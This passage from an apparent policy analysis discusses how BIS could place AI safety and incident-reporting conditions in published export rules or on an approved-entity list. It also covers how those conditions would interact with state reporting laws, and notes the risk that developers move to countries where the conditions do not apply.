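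Duties written into secret licences would share those licences' weaknesses. BIS could avoid this by publishing standard conditions in the EAR, as it did for approved data centers in January 2025. A published rule could also reduce duplicate reporting. California, New York and Illinois can each accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if it is at least as strict and aims to reduce catastrophic risk. A developer could then send one kind of report for a training run in Abu Dhabi and satisfy both federal and state requirements.

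The larger obstacle is that BIS would first have to make companies apply for licences again. Safety conditions in licences would not apply to OpenAI in the UAE or anyone in Norway, since neither needs a licence. BIS could instead attach the conditions to the approved-entity list, so that a company stayed on the list only while it met them. This would cover the largest American developers in the UAE without restoring a separate review of every shipment, but it would also give them a reason to build in countries where the conditions did not apply.
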